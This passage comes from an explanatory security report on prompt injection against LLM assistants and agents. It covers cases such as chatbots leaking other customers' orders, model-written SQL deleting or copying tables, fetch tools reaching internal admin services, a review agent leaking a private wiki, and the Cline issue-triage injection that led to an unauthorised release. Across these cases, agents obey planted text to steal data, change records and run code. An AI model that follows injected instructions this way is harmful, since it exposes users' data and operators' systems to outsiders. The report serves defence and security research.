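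Trusting a folder also has little bearing on agentjacking, because the malicious text in that attack came from an error-tracking service. The developers could have written every line of their project and still been exposed. Consenting to a project's contents doesn't cover everything the agent might read while working on it, and a developer can't inspect an error report that the agent hasn't fetched yet.

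## When can an injected model reach databases and internal services?

A coding agent works with the developer's permissions, but a support assistant usually works with the application's, which can be much wider than the customer's. Version C of the shop's assistant, for example, looks up orders through an account that can read every order.

Customers can't connect to this database directly, because the shop keeps it on an internal network and it accepts connections only from the shop's own software with a valid password. But they can send text to the assistant. The model turns that text into a tool call, and the lookup software, which runs inside the network and has the password, carries it out. Injected and legitimate requests come from the same software and use the same account, so the database can't distinguish them.

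An internal service of this kind can also run on a laptop. The flaw in aws-mcp-server let a crafted prompt run commands, but developers often run such servers on their own machines, where an outsider can't connect to them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that the outsider doesn't need a connection if the coding agent, which is already connected to the server, reads a file the outsider has written.

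### What the attacker needs

Four features of version C's design let an attacker obtain other customers' orders:

- The model has a tool that reaches the order database.
- The tool has more authority than the attacker. Its account can read every order, although a customer should see only their own.
- Neither the lookup software nor the database checks whether the order belongs to the person asking.
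- The attacker gets the result, because the model includes it in its reply.

An attacker who wants to change something doesn't need to see the result. If the assistant could also cancel orders, a cancellation would cause harm even if the attacker never saw a confirmation.

The check is sometimes missing because of how the shop identifies its customers. Singh and colleagues match OWASP's risk of "excessive agency", in which a model has too much freedom to act, to two older flaws, missing authentication and missing authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides what that person may do. Many shops let people buy without an account, and those customers also want to track their parcels. If the chatbot serves them without any sign-in, the lookup software has no identity to compare with the order, so anyone who knows an order number can look up that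 order.

The attacker may not even need to override the system prompt, since looking up orders is the model's normal job.

### Order lookups with no ownership check

In November 2025, Sumit Shah published an account of a chatbot that gave out other people's order details. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the model picked the order number out of a visitor's message and passed it to a lookup function, which searched the database and returned what it found. The function didn't check whether the visitor had signed in or whether the order was theirs.

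The order numbers were a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were at most a million, and nothing limited how many a visitor could try. The chatbot returned email addresses and full shipping details, and handled several orders in one request.

Security practitioners call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, which means that an application fetches a record using an identifier the user supplies, without checking that the user is allowed to see that record. On an ordinary website, the attacker might change an order number in the page's address. The chatbot made this somewhat easier, because the attacker could ask in plain language without knowing how the website requested its data.

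Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify Shah's requests as prompt injection, but a model that prioritized its instructions perfectly might have made the same tool calls. Even if the system prompt had told it to give details only to the order's owner, it had no reliable way to check whether the requester was the owner. The lookup function didn't check this either, but a developer could have fixed the function by requiring users to sign in.

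A shared chatbot service can bring this flaw to many shops at once. The security company Tenable (2026) found that a chatbot used by multiple online shops would give the purchases and shipping addresses of arbitrary customers to users who had not signed in. Tenable's advisory lists no known solution.

Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes another case, in which a tester tried prompt injection on a client's public chatbot and failed every time to get it outside its set limits. Although the chatbot would have scored well on a test of injection resistance, it then offered to show the first hundred entries in a table. When the tester accepted, it returned a hundred rows of sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

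People looking for flaws found all three cases, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. Based on these cases, a simple first test for a developer would be to politely ask the assistant for someone else's record.

### When the model writes the database query

The shop's lookup tool limits the model to one kind of request, since the model supplies only an order number and the shop's developers wrote the query. Other assistants let the model write the whole query, so that users can ask questions the developers didn't anticipate. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, studied what an attacker can do with such an assistant. They examined LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks that handle a question in three steps:

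1. The framework combines the user's question with a description of the database and asks the model for a query in SQL.
2. It runs the query on the database.
3. It gives the results to the model, which writes an answer in ordinary language.

LangChain offered a simple version that ran one query per question and an agent version that could run several.

The researchers built a job site with a chatbot. Its database had one table of job postings and another of users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the chatbot's account could read, change or delete anything in both. The attacker could use only the chat window and the site's ordinary forms, and didn't know the tables' names, but could easily learn them because neither framework had measures to stop the model from describing the database to anyone who asked.

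The table gives the success rates with GPT-3.5, over 20 runs of each attack.

| Attack | One-query version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, with no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Change records, with no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the table of users, with no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Change the database despite a rule against it | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | 100% | 100% |
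| Give other users a false answer, through planted text | 100% | 60% |
| Change a victim's email address, through planted text | Not possible | 100% |

These rates measure how reliably a finished attack can be repeated. Pedro and colleagues had already revised the wording of each attack until it worked, so the rates don't measure how difficult each attack was to find.

With LangChain's default prompt, the model wrote whatever query the user requested, so the attacker had nothing to override. The researchers then added a rule against changing the database, which stopped their first, crude attempt but not a reworded one. To protect users' privacy, they had the application put the signed-in user's ID number in the prompt, with an instruction to return only that user's records. An attacker got around this by claiming to be a different user. The application had the signed-in user's identity, but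 the model received both that information and the attacker's claim as text.

In the last two attacks, the attacker put instructions in a job posting and waited for another user to ask about jobs. In one, the chatbot told the user there were no jobs. In the other, the agent replaced the user's email address with the attacker's, then answered the question as if nothing had happened. The attacker could then have used the site's password recovery to take over the account.

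Pedro and colleagues repeated their attacks against prompt rules on six more models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Every model capable enough to run the chatbot was vulnerable, though GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address but then mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the change. The researchers attributed this to difficulty with complicated instructions, not to the models recognising the attack.

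They also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, which they installed on their own machines. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and type of attack. An automated attacker, a small language model trained on earlier attack prompts, succeeded in 11.

| Model in the application | Analysts | Automated attacker |
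|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The stronger model therefore defended well against the automated attacker but did not stop the analysts. Two limits in the applications' code worked better, because each made at least one type of attack impossible whichever model the application used. Dataherald blocked any query that would change the database, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question.

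None of the five applications had prompt rules about which users could read which data. That may be reasonable for a company's internal analysis tool if all its users are allowed to see the whole database. On a public website, it would let any visitor read everything the chatbot's account can access.

#### Checking the query outside the model

Pedro and colleagues built four defences and added them to LangChain. Two are ordinary programs that process the model's query before the database receives it. One allows only queries that read data, and it blocked all the attacks that tried to delete or change records. The other rewrites each query to cover only the records that the user may see. If an attacker gets the model to request everyone's email address, the database returns only the attacker's own. A false claim of identity in the conversation doesn't help, because the program processes only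 the query. Each program took less than two milliseconds on average.

The third defence puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. In the researchers' tests, this blocked the attacks that read other people's data. But the model could still send a query if it classed the supplied data as insufficient, so the protection depends partly on the model's behaviour unless the developer also removes its access to the sensitive tables.

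The fourth defense is a second language model that checks query results for planted instructions before the first model reads them. It was the only one of the four that dealt with the false answer about jobs. That attack uses a harmless query for job postings, so a program that checks queries has nothing to block.

The second model detected all 60 planted prompts from the analysts' work and 99.55% of a set of 1,120 that included machine-written variations. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. However, the tests were fixed, and nobody in the study tried to write planted text that would deceive this detector.

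Parameterised queries don't work in the usual way here because the model writes the command itself. Pedro and colleagues recommend going back to fixed queries where possible and letting the model supply only the values, as the shop's lookup tool does.

#### How far do these results apply today?

The models in this study are several generations old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 and didn't succeed, but they didn't try to improve the prompts. A current model would probably refuse to delete a table of users for a stranger. It might still copy the table if its instructions didn't mark the data as private, because the developers built the assistant to retrieve data.

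Public reports of companies losing a database this way remain rare. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, suggest that companies disclose few incidents and that such assistants are fairly new. They cite three published vulnerabilities in such frameworks, and cases in which attackers could bypass tools that developers had assumed were read-only. This is good evidence that the weakness exists in software people use, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone exploits it.

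### Making a server send the request

A company's internal network also contains web services, such as user administration pages. Many of these accept requests from any machine inside the network, on the assumption that outsiders can't reach them. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address that the server can reach but the attacker can't.

An attacker may be able to reach internal services through an assistant that has a tool for fetching web addresses. The attacker tries to get the model to pass an internal address to the tool. If the model does, the server running the tool sends the request from inside the network.

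Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle to measure how readily different models would do this. It is a concert information site whose assistant answers questions about events, prices and reviews. The model has one tool, which fetches the page at a given web address and returns the first part of it. An administration service on the same machine can list, create and delete users. It accepts connections only from that machine, so a visitor can't contact it directly, but the assistant's tool can.

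The attacker in the experiment could chat with the assistant and post reviews, but had no password or inside knowledge. The attacker could guess the address of the administration service because such addresses often follow common naming conventions. In every test, the attacker supplied the full address, so the experiment measured whether the model would pass it on.

There were five scenarios:

- Port probing: the attacker tries to learn from the assistant's reply whether some other service is running on the machine.
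- Reading records: the assistant fetches a list of users and repeats their personal details.
- Changing data: the assistant sends a request that deletes a user or an event, then reports the confirmation.
- Blind change: the request has the same kind of effect, but the service returns an empty response.
- Planted text: the attacker hides an instruction in a review, and the assistant reads it when another user asks about the event.

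Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran ten trials of each scenario on seven models in April 2026. They then repeated the tests with a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and events and instructed the model to refuse anything else. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of ten. For the four direct scenarios, it shows results from the original prompt, because the stricter one stopped every direct attempt on every model.

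| Model | Port probing | Reading records | Changing data | Blind change | Planted text, original prompt | Planted text, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
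| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same for every model, so the differences in compliance came from the choice of model alone. Llama 3.3 complied in all 40 direct trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not comply in any scenario.

The models in between were less predictable. Gemini and GPT-oss changed data in all ten trials when the service sent a confirmation, but in none when it sent an empty response, even though the damage would have been the same. A developer who tested only with empty responses would have concluded that both models were safe.

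The scoring may also miss some cases in which the model sent the request. Except in the blind scenario, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model both sent the request and repeated the result to the user. If a model fetched the list of users but declined to reveal it, the attack would have counted as a failure even though the request had reached the administration service. In the blind scenario, the researchers checked a server log instead, which is a better test of whether the model can be made to send a request.

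#### Ten trials in one conversation

The researchers ran all ten trials of a scenario in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Once a model has complied or refused, it may be more likely to do the same again. Claude Opus 4.6 began the port-probing trials with long explanations and ended them with refusals of about one word. A score of ten out of ten may therefore reflect little more than one decision that the model repeated.

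Even ten independent trials would leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack with a 26% chance of working each time would still fail ten times in a row in about 5% of experiments. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude are more convincing taken together, because each model refused in all five scenarios, but they don't rule out an occasional success. The researchers also didn't adapt their prompts to the models that refused.

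#### What did the stricter prompt change?

Direct requests, in which the user gave the assistant an address to fetch, worked well with the original prompt partly because it didn't restrict which addresses the assistant's tool could fetch. When the stricter prompt added such a restriction, all seven models followed it over the user's request.

Planted text was less effective than direct requests against most of the models. DeepSeek and Qwen obeyed nearly every direct request but ignored the planted one every time. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. The user asked TicketOracle about a concert and requested nothing from the administration service, which may have made the instruction in the review easier to recognise as out of place.

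With the stricter prompt, the planted text succeeded against Llama in all ten trials, up from six. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack more effective on this model, but for these trials they had also reworded the planted text as an update to the list of permitted addresses. Either change could have caused the rise. So could chance, because each set of trials took place in one conversation. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-oss, where successes fell from five to zero.

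The result on Llama is still a reason not to rely on such a list. The list existed only as text in the prompt, and the tool would fetch any address it received, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sometimes write as if the list blocked addresses before the model could act on them. If the tool itself had checked the list, a false update in a review would have made no difference.

TicketOracle met all the other conditions for a successful attack. The tool had no restrictions, the administration service didn't require a password, and the service deleted users in response to the kind of request a browser sends to load a page, which by convention shouldn't change anything. The table therefore measures how often a model will pass on a harmful request, but real applications may block that request later.

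An assistant could also reach an internal service without a tool for fetching addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario, based on analogy with known attacks but not tested, in which an assistant writes documents in XML, a structured text format that some older business systems require. An XML document can refer to a file or web address, and a badly configured program will fetch whatever the document refers to. If an attacker got the model to include a reference to an internal service, such a program would send a request to that service when it read the document.

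### An agent with a reviewer's permissions

In the order-lookup and TicketOracle cases, the backend acted on a request without checking who had made it. An agent with an authorized user's permissions can also give an outsider access to a backend that does check.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a case of this from July. Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where companies store code, documentation and plans for software projects. The attacker could propose code changes in one project but had no access to another. The attacker hid text in a proposed change. When a reviewer had an AI agent look at the proposal, the agent read the hidden text, used the reviewer's permissions to open the closed project and posted confidential content from its wiki where the attacker could read it.

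The permission check worked correctly, since the agent was acting as the reviewer, who was entitled to read the wiki. The agent had more authority than the attacker but no more than the reviewer. Restricting a tool to the current user's permissions would have prevented the leak in the order-lookup case, but it would not have been enough here.

Microsoft had a method for marking untrusted text so that a model could recognise it, but applied it inconsistently. Consistent marking would probably have made the attack less likely to work, though whether the injected instructions were followed would still have depended on the model.

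The victim may also have trouble finding out what happened. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, warns that Azure DevOps records everything an agent does under the human user's name. The log would therefore name the reviewer as the person who opened the wiki and posted its contents. Unless the company kept a separate record of the agent's tool calls, the reviewer might have to explain an action they didn't know about.

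The shop could face a similar problem after fixing version C so that its lookup service returns only the signed-in customer's orders. An attacker who types an injection into the chat can then retrieve only their own orders. But if they post a malicious review, it can still influence the assistant while another customer is using it, when the assistant is allowed to read that customer's orders.

The attacker then needs a way to get the data out. If the chat window loads images from outside addresses, the model can put the order details in an image's address, as in OWASP's scenario. If the assistant can send emails or post reviews, it could send the data that way instead. If it can only reply to the customer in plain text, the attacker has no direct way to receive the data, though the customer might pass it on by calling a fake support number that the assistant recommended.

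## How do the goals combine in real attacks, and how common are they?

Stealing customers' order details through a malicious review takes several steps, from getting the assistant to read the review to getting the data out. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks like this into seven stages. "Promptware" is the paper's term for text, images or audio that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which helps defenders find places to interrupt it. The arms company Lockheed Martin published a well-known kill chain for computer intrusions in 2011.

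### The seven stages

Brodt and colleagues applied their kill chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows how many cases in their list included each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context. | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's rules. | 33 |
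| Reconnaissance | The injected model examines its context to find out which tools and data it can use. | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays where the model will read it again, such as a mailbox or the model's stored memory. | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker. | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users. | 11 |
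| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or running code. | 36 |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Morris II, a self-copying attack (or worm) that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, went through five. The injected text arrived in an email and used role-play to get an email assistant's model past its restrictions. The text stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again later. The assistant then leaked data, sent spam and copied the text into outgoing emails, which could infect the recipients' assistants.

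No case in the list has more than five stages. The paper's abstract reports that at least 21 of the 36 cases had four or more, though the list contains 22 such cases. The introduction gives 15, which counts only cases from 2025 and January 2026.

Overriding the system prompt counts mainly as privilege escalation. The name is a little confusing because the model doesn't gain any permissions, and the attacker can only get it to use the ones it already has. Running code is an action on objective, and five of the 36 cases ended in remote code execution. Reaching a backend system can be lateral movement if the model uses one application to get into another, or an action on objective if it just returns the data.

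Code execution can also start a second, conventional attack. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, the attacker used prompt injection only to get the first code running. After that, the attacker controlled the machine through ordinary remote-control malware and no longer needed the model.

### What does the comparison with malware add?

The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what happens after the model follows an injection. For example, researchers used a web page to store instructions in ChatGPT's memory. These instructions influenced later conversations, so closing the page would not have protected the user. A development team can check which stages its application allows.

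But the list is weak evidence about what criminals do, because nearly all of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. The clearest financial loss was in November 2024, when somebody got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but this was a game whose makers had challenged the public to win the money. Brodt and colleagues also count a theft from the trading bot AIXBT as promptware, but one of the two news reports they cite attributes it to unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard.

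Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have evolved. None of their three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. But they chose prominent cases, and only three were from 2023. Researchers may also have demonstrated longer attacks because products had gained memory and more tools. The trend shows that longer attacks became possible, but it doesn't establish that they became common.

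The number of stages doesn't measure severity either. The attack that ran code through Devin had only three stages. Asking version C of the shop's assistant for someone else's order takes two, initial access and an action on objective. Thinking of injected text as malware might lead the shop to buy a scanner for malicious prompts instead of adding the missing ownership check.

### From a GitHub issue to an unauthorised release

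In February 2026, a real attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the weakness to an automated workflow that used Claude to sort issues, the public bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub. The chain had five steps:

1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude would read it. The workflow also allowed Claude to run shell commands.
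2. An injection in the issue's title could make Claude run the attacker's code on the temporary machine that handled the issue.
3. This machine could not change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker could replace files in the cache with altered ones.
4. The nightly workflow loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code. This workflow had access to the tokens, or secret keys, for publishing Cline.
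5. The attacker used one of these tokens to publish a package on npm, a public registry from which developers install software.

All three goals appear in this chain. The injection replaced the model's task, the model ran code, and the code opened a way to a release system that outsiders couldn't reach. Only the first two steps involved a language model, and the others used weaknesses that security researchers already knew about.

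#### Forty-seven days

Cline had plenty of time to prevent the release. Its developers added the workflow on 21 December 2025, and the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Khan's account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), lists several more attempts to reach the company, none of which got a useful reply. After Khan published the flaw on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

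While doing this, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, 47 days after the first report, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

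This person probably got the token through prompt injection, but that is not certain. Cline explains what an attacker could have done with the workflow but does not identify the issue used in the attack. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the issue workflow the most obvious way in, though not a proven one. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had seen Khan's publicly visible test of the injection and used it before Khan published the flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives a less certain account, in which an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the injection.

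Khan had tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, and it worked every time. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted most of the obviously harmful instructions in the skill-file tests by Schmotz and colleagues. Khan's text looked like a routine technical step, which may explain much of the difference. A company that relied on the model's average resistance would have badly underestimated this workflow's risk.

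#### What the attacker gained

The attacker gained the ability to publish software under Cline's name that would run on developers' computers. They released a version of the package identical to the previous one except for one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of computers may be lower because one computer can download a package more than once.

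Several things limited the harm:

- Cline published a corrected version after about eight hours and revoked the token.
- It had successfully replaced the tokens for its editor extension on 9 February. The extension was a much bigger target, and according to Khan the company had recently celebrated 5 million installs.
- The attacker chose not to include anything malicious.

The last of these probably mattered most to the people who installed version 2.3.0. Cline describes the impact on users as low, which is a fair description of what happened, but nothing in the release system would have stopped the attacker from doing much more, such as adding a program that stole passwords.

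Cline has since made changes that don't depend on a model more resistant to prompt injection. It removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and it tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

### Why does OWASP rank prompt injection first?

OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list even though public records contain relatively few cases. The list combines a vote among security practitioners with incident data, which Invicti says OWASP analysed for the first time this year. Cyber Security News reports that the vote counted for roughly 75% and the incidents for roughly 25%. It also reports that the data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of harm caused by AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP's announcement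 gives the number of incidents only as "thousands".

By incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Its first place therefore comes from the vote. Suppose each risk had a score from 0 to 1 on both measures, which may not be how OWASP did it. A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents at all would score

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

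A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above 0.67 to overtake the top-ranked risk. With these weights, the incident data can reorder risks that practitioners worry about equally, but can hardly displace their biggest worry from first place.

OWASP explains the low count by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the databases understate a risk that well-defended companies spend a lot of money containing. The simpler explanation is that successful attacks are still rare.

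If OWASP is right, the many companies that don't work hard to prevent injection should still turn up as victims. The chatbots that disclosed other customers' orders had almost no protection, yet researchers were the ones who exposed the problem. Well-defended teams should also have records of many blocked attacks, and publishing them would be the best way to support OWASP's argument. Without those records, the explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost any low number of reported attacks.

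However, the count may be too low for other reasons. If an injection leaks customer records, whoever classifies the incident may file it under sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second on the list. Victims may also not notice an injection, or may find only a log that attributes the action to an employee, as could have happened in the Azure DevOps case. Collections of AI harm probably favour harm that the public can see. OWASP found that misinformation was among the top risks by number of incidents, and a chatbot's false answer is much easier to notice than a hidden instruction in an email.

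The collection could also overstate the number of attacks, since vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. So the incident data can't show how common prompt injection is, but it gives a reason to read first place on the list as a judgement about potential harm rather than a measure of how often attacks happen.

### What do scans of the web count?

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searching 1.2 billion addresses on the public web for injections. Most of their data came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added smaller samples from two services that scan internet-connected machines.

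The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. They checked whether each match was an instruction to an AI system. About half were not, and came from pages such as tutorials that discuss prompt injection. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows their main aims, leaving out two small groups. One injection can have several aims.

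| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce useless output | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Change the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a database or system command | 157 | 24 |
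| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Website operators placed about 80% of these injections themselves, often to keep AI systems from collecting their content, and most of the injections are not attempts to break into anything. Comments and other user contributions accounted for only 1.4%, so the malicious review in the shop example is unusual on the public web.

The last two rows are closest to the attacks in the previous three sections and cover at most 151 pages, about one in eight million of the addresses searched. The phrase list would have missed unusual wording and most languages other than English, so Khodayari and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound. They also note that their data may underrepresent pages behind a login.

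#### How often did models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections worked. They chose 100 and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed models, such as GPT, followed it in five of 800 runs.

Small models did worst on plain text, where they followed the injected instructions 8% of the time. Plain text removes signs that a passage was hidden on the original page, such as its formatting code. The rates were lower when the models received the page's full code, partly because it was often too long for them to produce a usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

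These rates are much lower than the success rates in most of the tests described earlier, where researchers designed the attacks to succeed. They also come from summarising, a task with little at stake.

#### Is the number growing?

Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a few injections meant to steal data or delete files. Most of these were simple, and some looked like experiments by individual website owners. The researchers saw few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

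Detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so we can't tell whether this means thousands of new pages or a handful. Both studies rely on Common Crawl, so the second is not really independent confirmation of the first.

Google also suggests that serious attacks may have been rare because attackers used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and because even AI systems that obeyed the injected instructions often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. This supports the view that few criminals have bothered with such attacks so far, but Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

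Neither scan provides much evidence about targeted attacks. Common Crawl doesn't contain private email, company documents or most social media, all of which agents may read. In the Cline case, a single issue title could have been enough to obtain the publishing tokens, but one more injection would not have visibly changed either study's totals.

### Evidence of use by criminals

Other reports from 2026 describe injections with clearly criminal aims. In April, the security company Forcepoint found ten on live websites, including some meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In July, another security company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Indirect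 Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

These are attempts, and a page of this kind earns its author money only if an agent that can make payments reads it, obeys it and meets no further check. We also can't estimate how many such pages exist from these ten examples, because Forcepoint was looking for malicious ones.

Criminals have also started to sell prompt injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company saw people on closed criminal forums developing indirect injection tools and advertising them by subscription. This is good evidence that criminals are interested, since sellers presumably expect to find buyers, but weaker evidence that the tools work, because sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

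The best evidence of actual use comes from cases with victims. One is the unauthorised Cline release, although the attacker's identity and motive are unknown. In another, Pandex's researchers found somebody distributing malware through faulty software references in documentation for agents, though this only loosely counts as prompt injection.

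## Which defences limit each goal?

A criminal who buys an injection tool still needs an application where an obeyed instruction yields money or data, and developers control what their applications can do. By David C's reasoning, an injection can do no more than the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Developers can therefore consider what a stranger could do with those tools and remove any that pose an unacceptable risk.

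Developers can make a model less likely to follow an injection by training it, marking untrusted text or filtering out suspected attacks. Deterministic safeguards are ordinary software that allows or blocks an action by a fixed rule, so they still work when the model follows an injection. David C recommends concentrating on these safeguards.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

An application can make the source of untrusted text clearer to the model by putting delimiters around the text, marking it throughout or encoding it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) calls these techniques spotlighting and reports that they significantly reduced attack success across several tasks and models.

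A later test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It compared ten defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel and workplace chat tasks while reading text that may contain injections. Spotlighting lowered the success rate of a fixed attack from 59% to 52% against GPT-4o-mini, but the rate rose from 50% to 54% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Filters did much better against the fixed attack, but not against an adaptive one that another model revised over six rounds. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. With DataFilter, another filter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 67% to 44%.

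The filters failed most often when users gave open-ended instructions. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document or message asked. In the second case, an injection can look like another task the user wants done, so a filter has little to detect.

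Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even a 99% detection rate is not good enough for application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. I think this is right for an application where one successful attack would be a disaster, but too strict where other safeguards limit the harm, because a filter that stops most attacks leaves fewer for those safeguards to handle. David C recommends marking untrusted text, but warns against any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection.

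### Giving the model less to misuse

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers applications that let a model do damage when an injection or an ordinary mistake makes its output wrong. It gives three causes: excessive functionality, where the model has tools it doesn't need; excessive permissions, where its tools have too much access to other systems; and excessive autonomy, where nothing checks a high-impact action before it happens.

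In OWASP's example, an assistant reads a user's email to summarise it, but the developer has chosen a tool that can also send messages. An injection in an incoming email makes the assistant search the mailbox and forward what it finds. The developer could prevent this with a tool that only reads, or with a login to the mail service that doesn't permit sending. They could also require the user to press "send" on every message.

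Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. How to apply it depends on which of the attacker's three goals the developer is trying to prevent.

**Overriding the system prompt.** No deterministic safeguard can guarantee that a model will follow its instructions, but developers can enforce important rules outside the prompt. OWASP advises them to have the systems that carry out requests check that each one is authorised, instead of relying on the model to decide. The system prompt can still set the assistant's tone and topics, where a failure does less harm.

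**Running code.** The safest choice is a tool that can do only what the application needs. If an application needs to write its output to a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files over one that runs any shell command. If an application must run model-written code, developers can isolate it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a sandbox with only the necessary network connections, and notes that sandboxing need not make the agent less useful.

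A sandbox doesn't protect data that the developer puts inside it. If an assistant analyses a customer database in a sandbox and shows the user a chart, an injected script can put customers' details in the chart. The developer also has to restrict which data goes into the sandbox.

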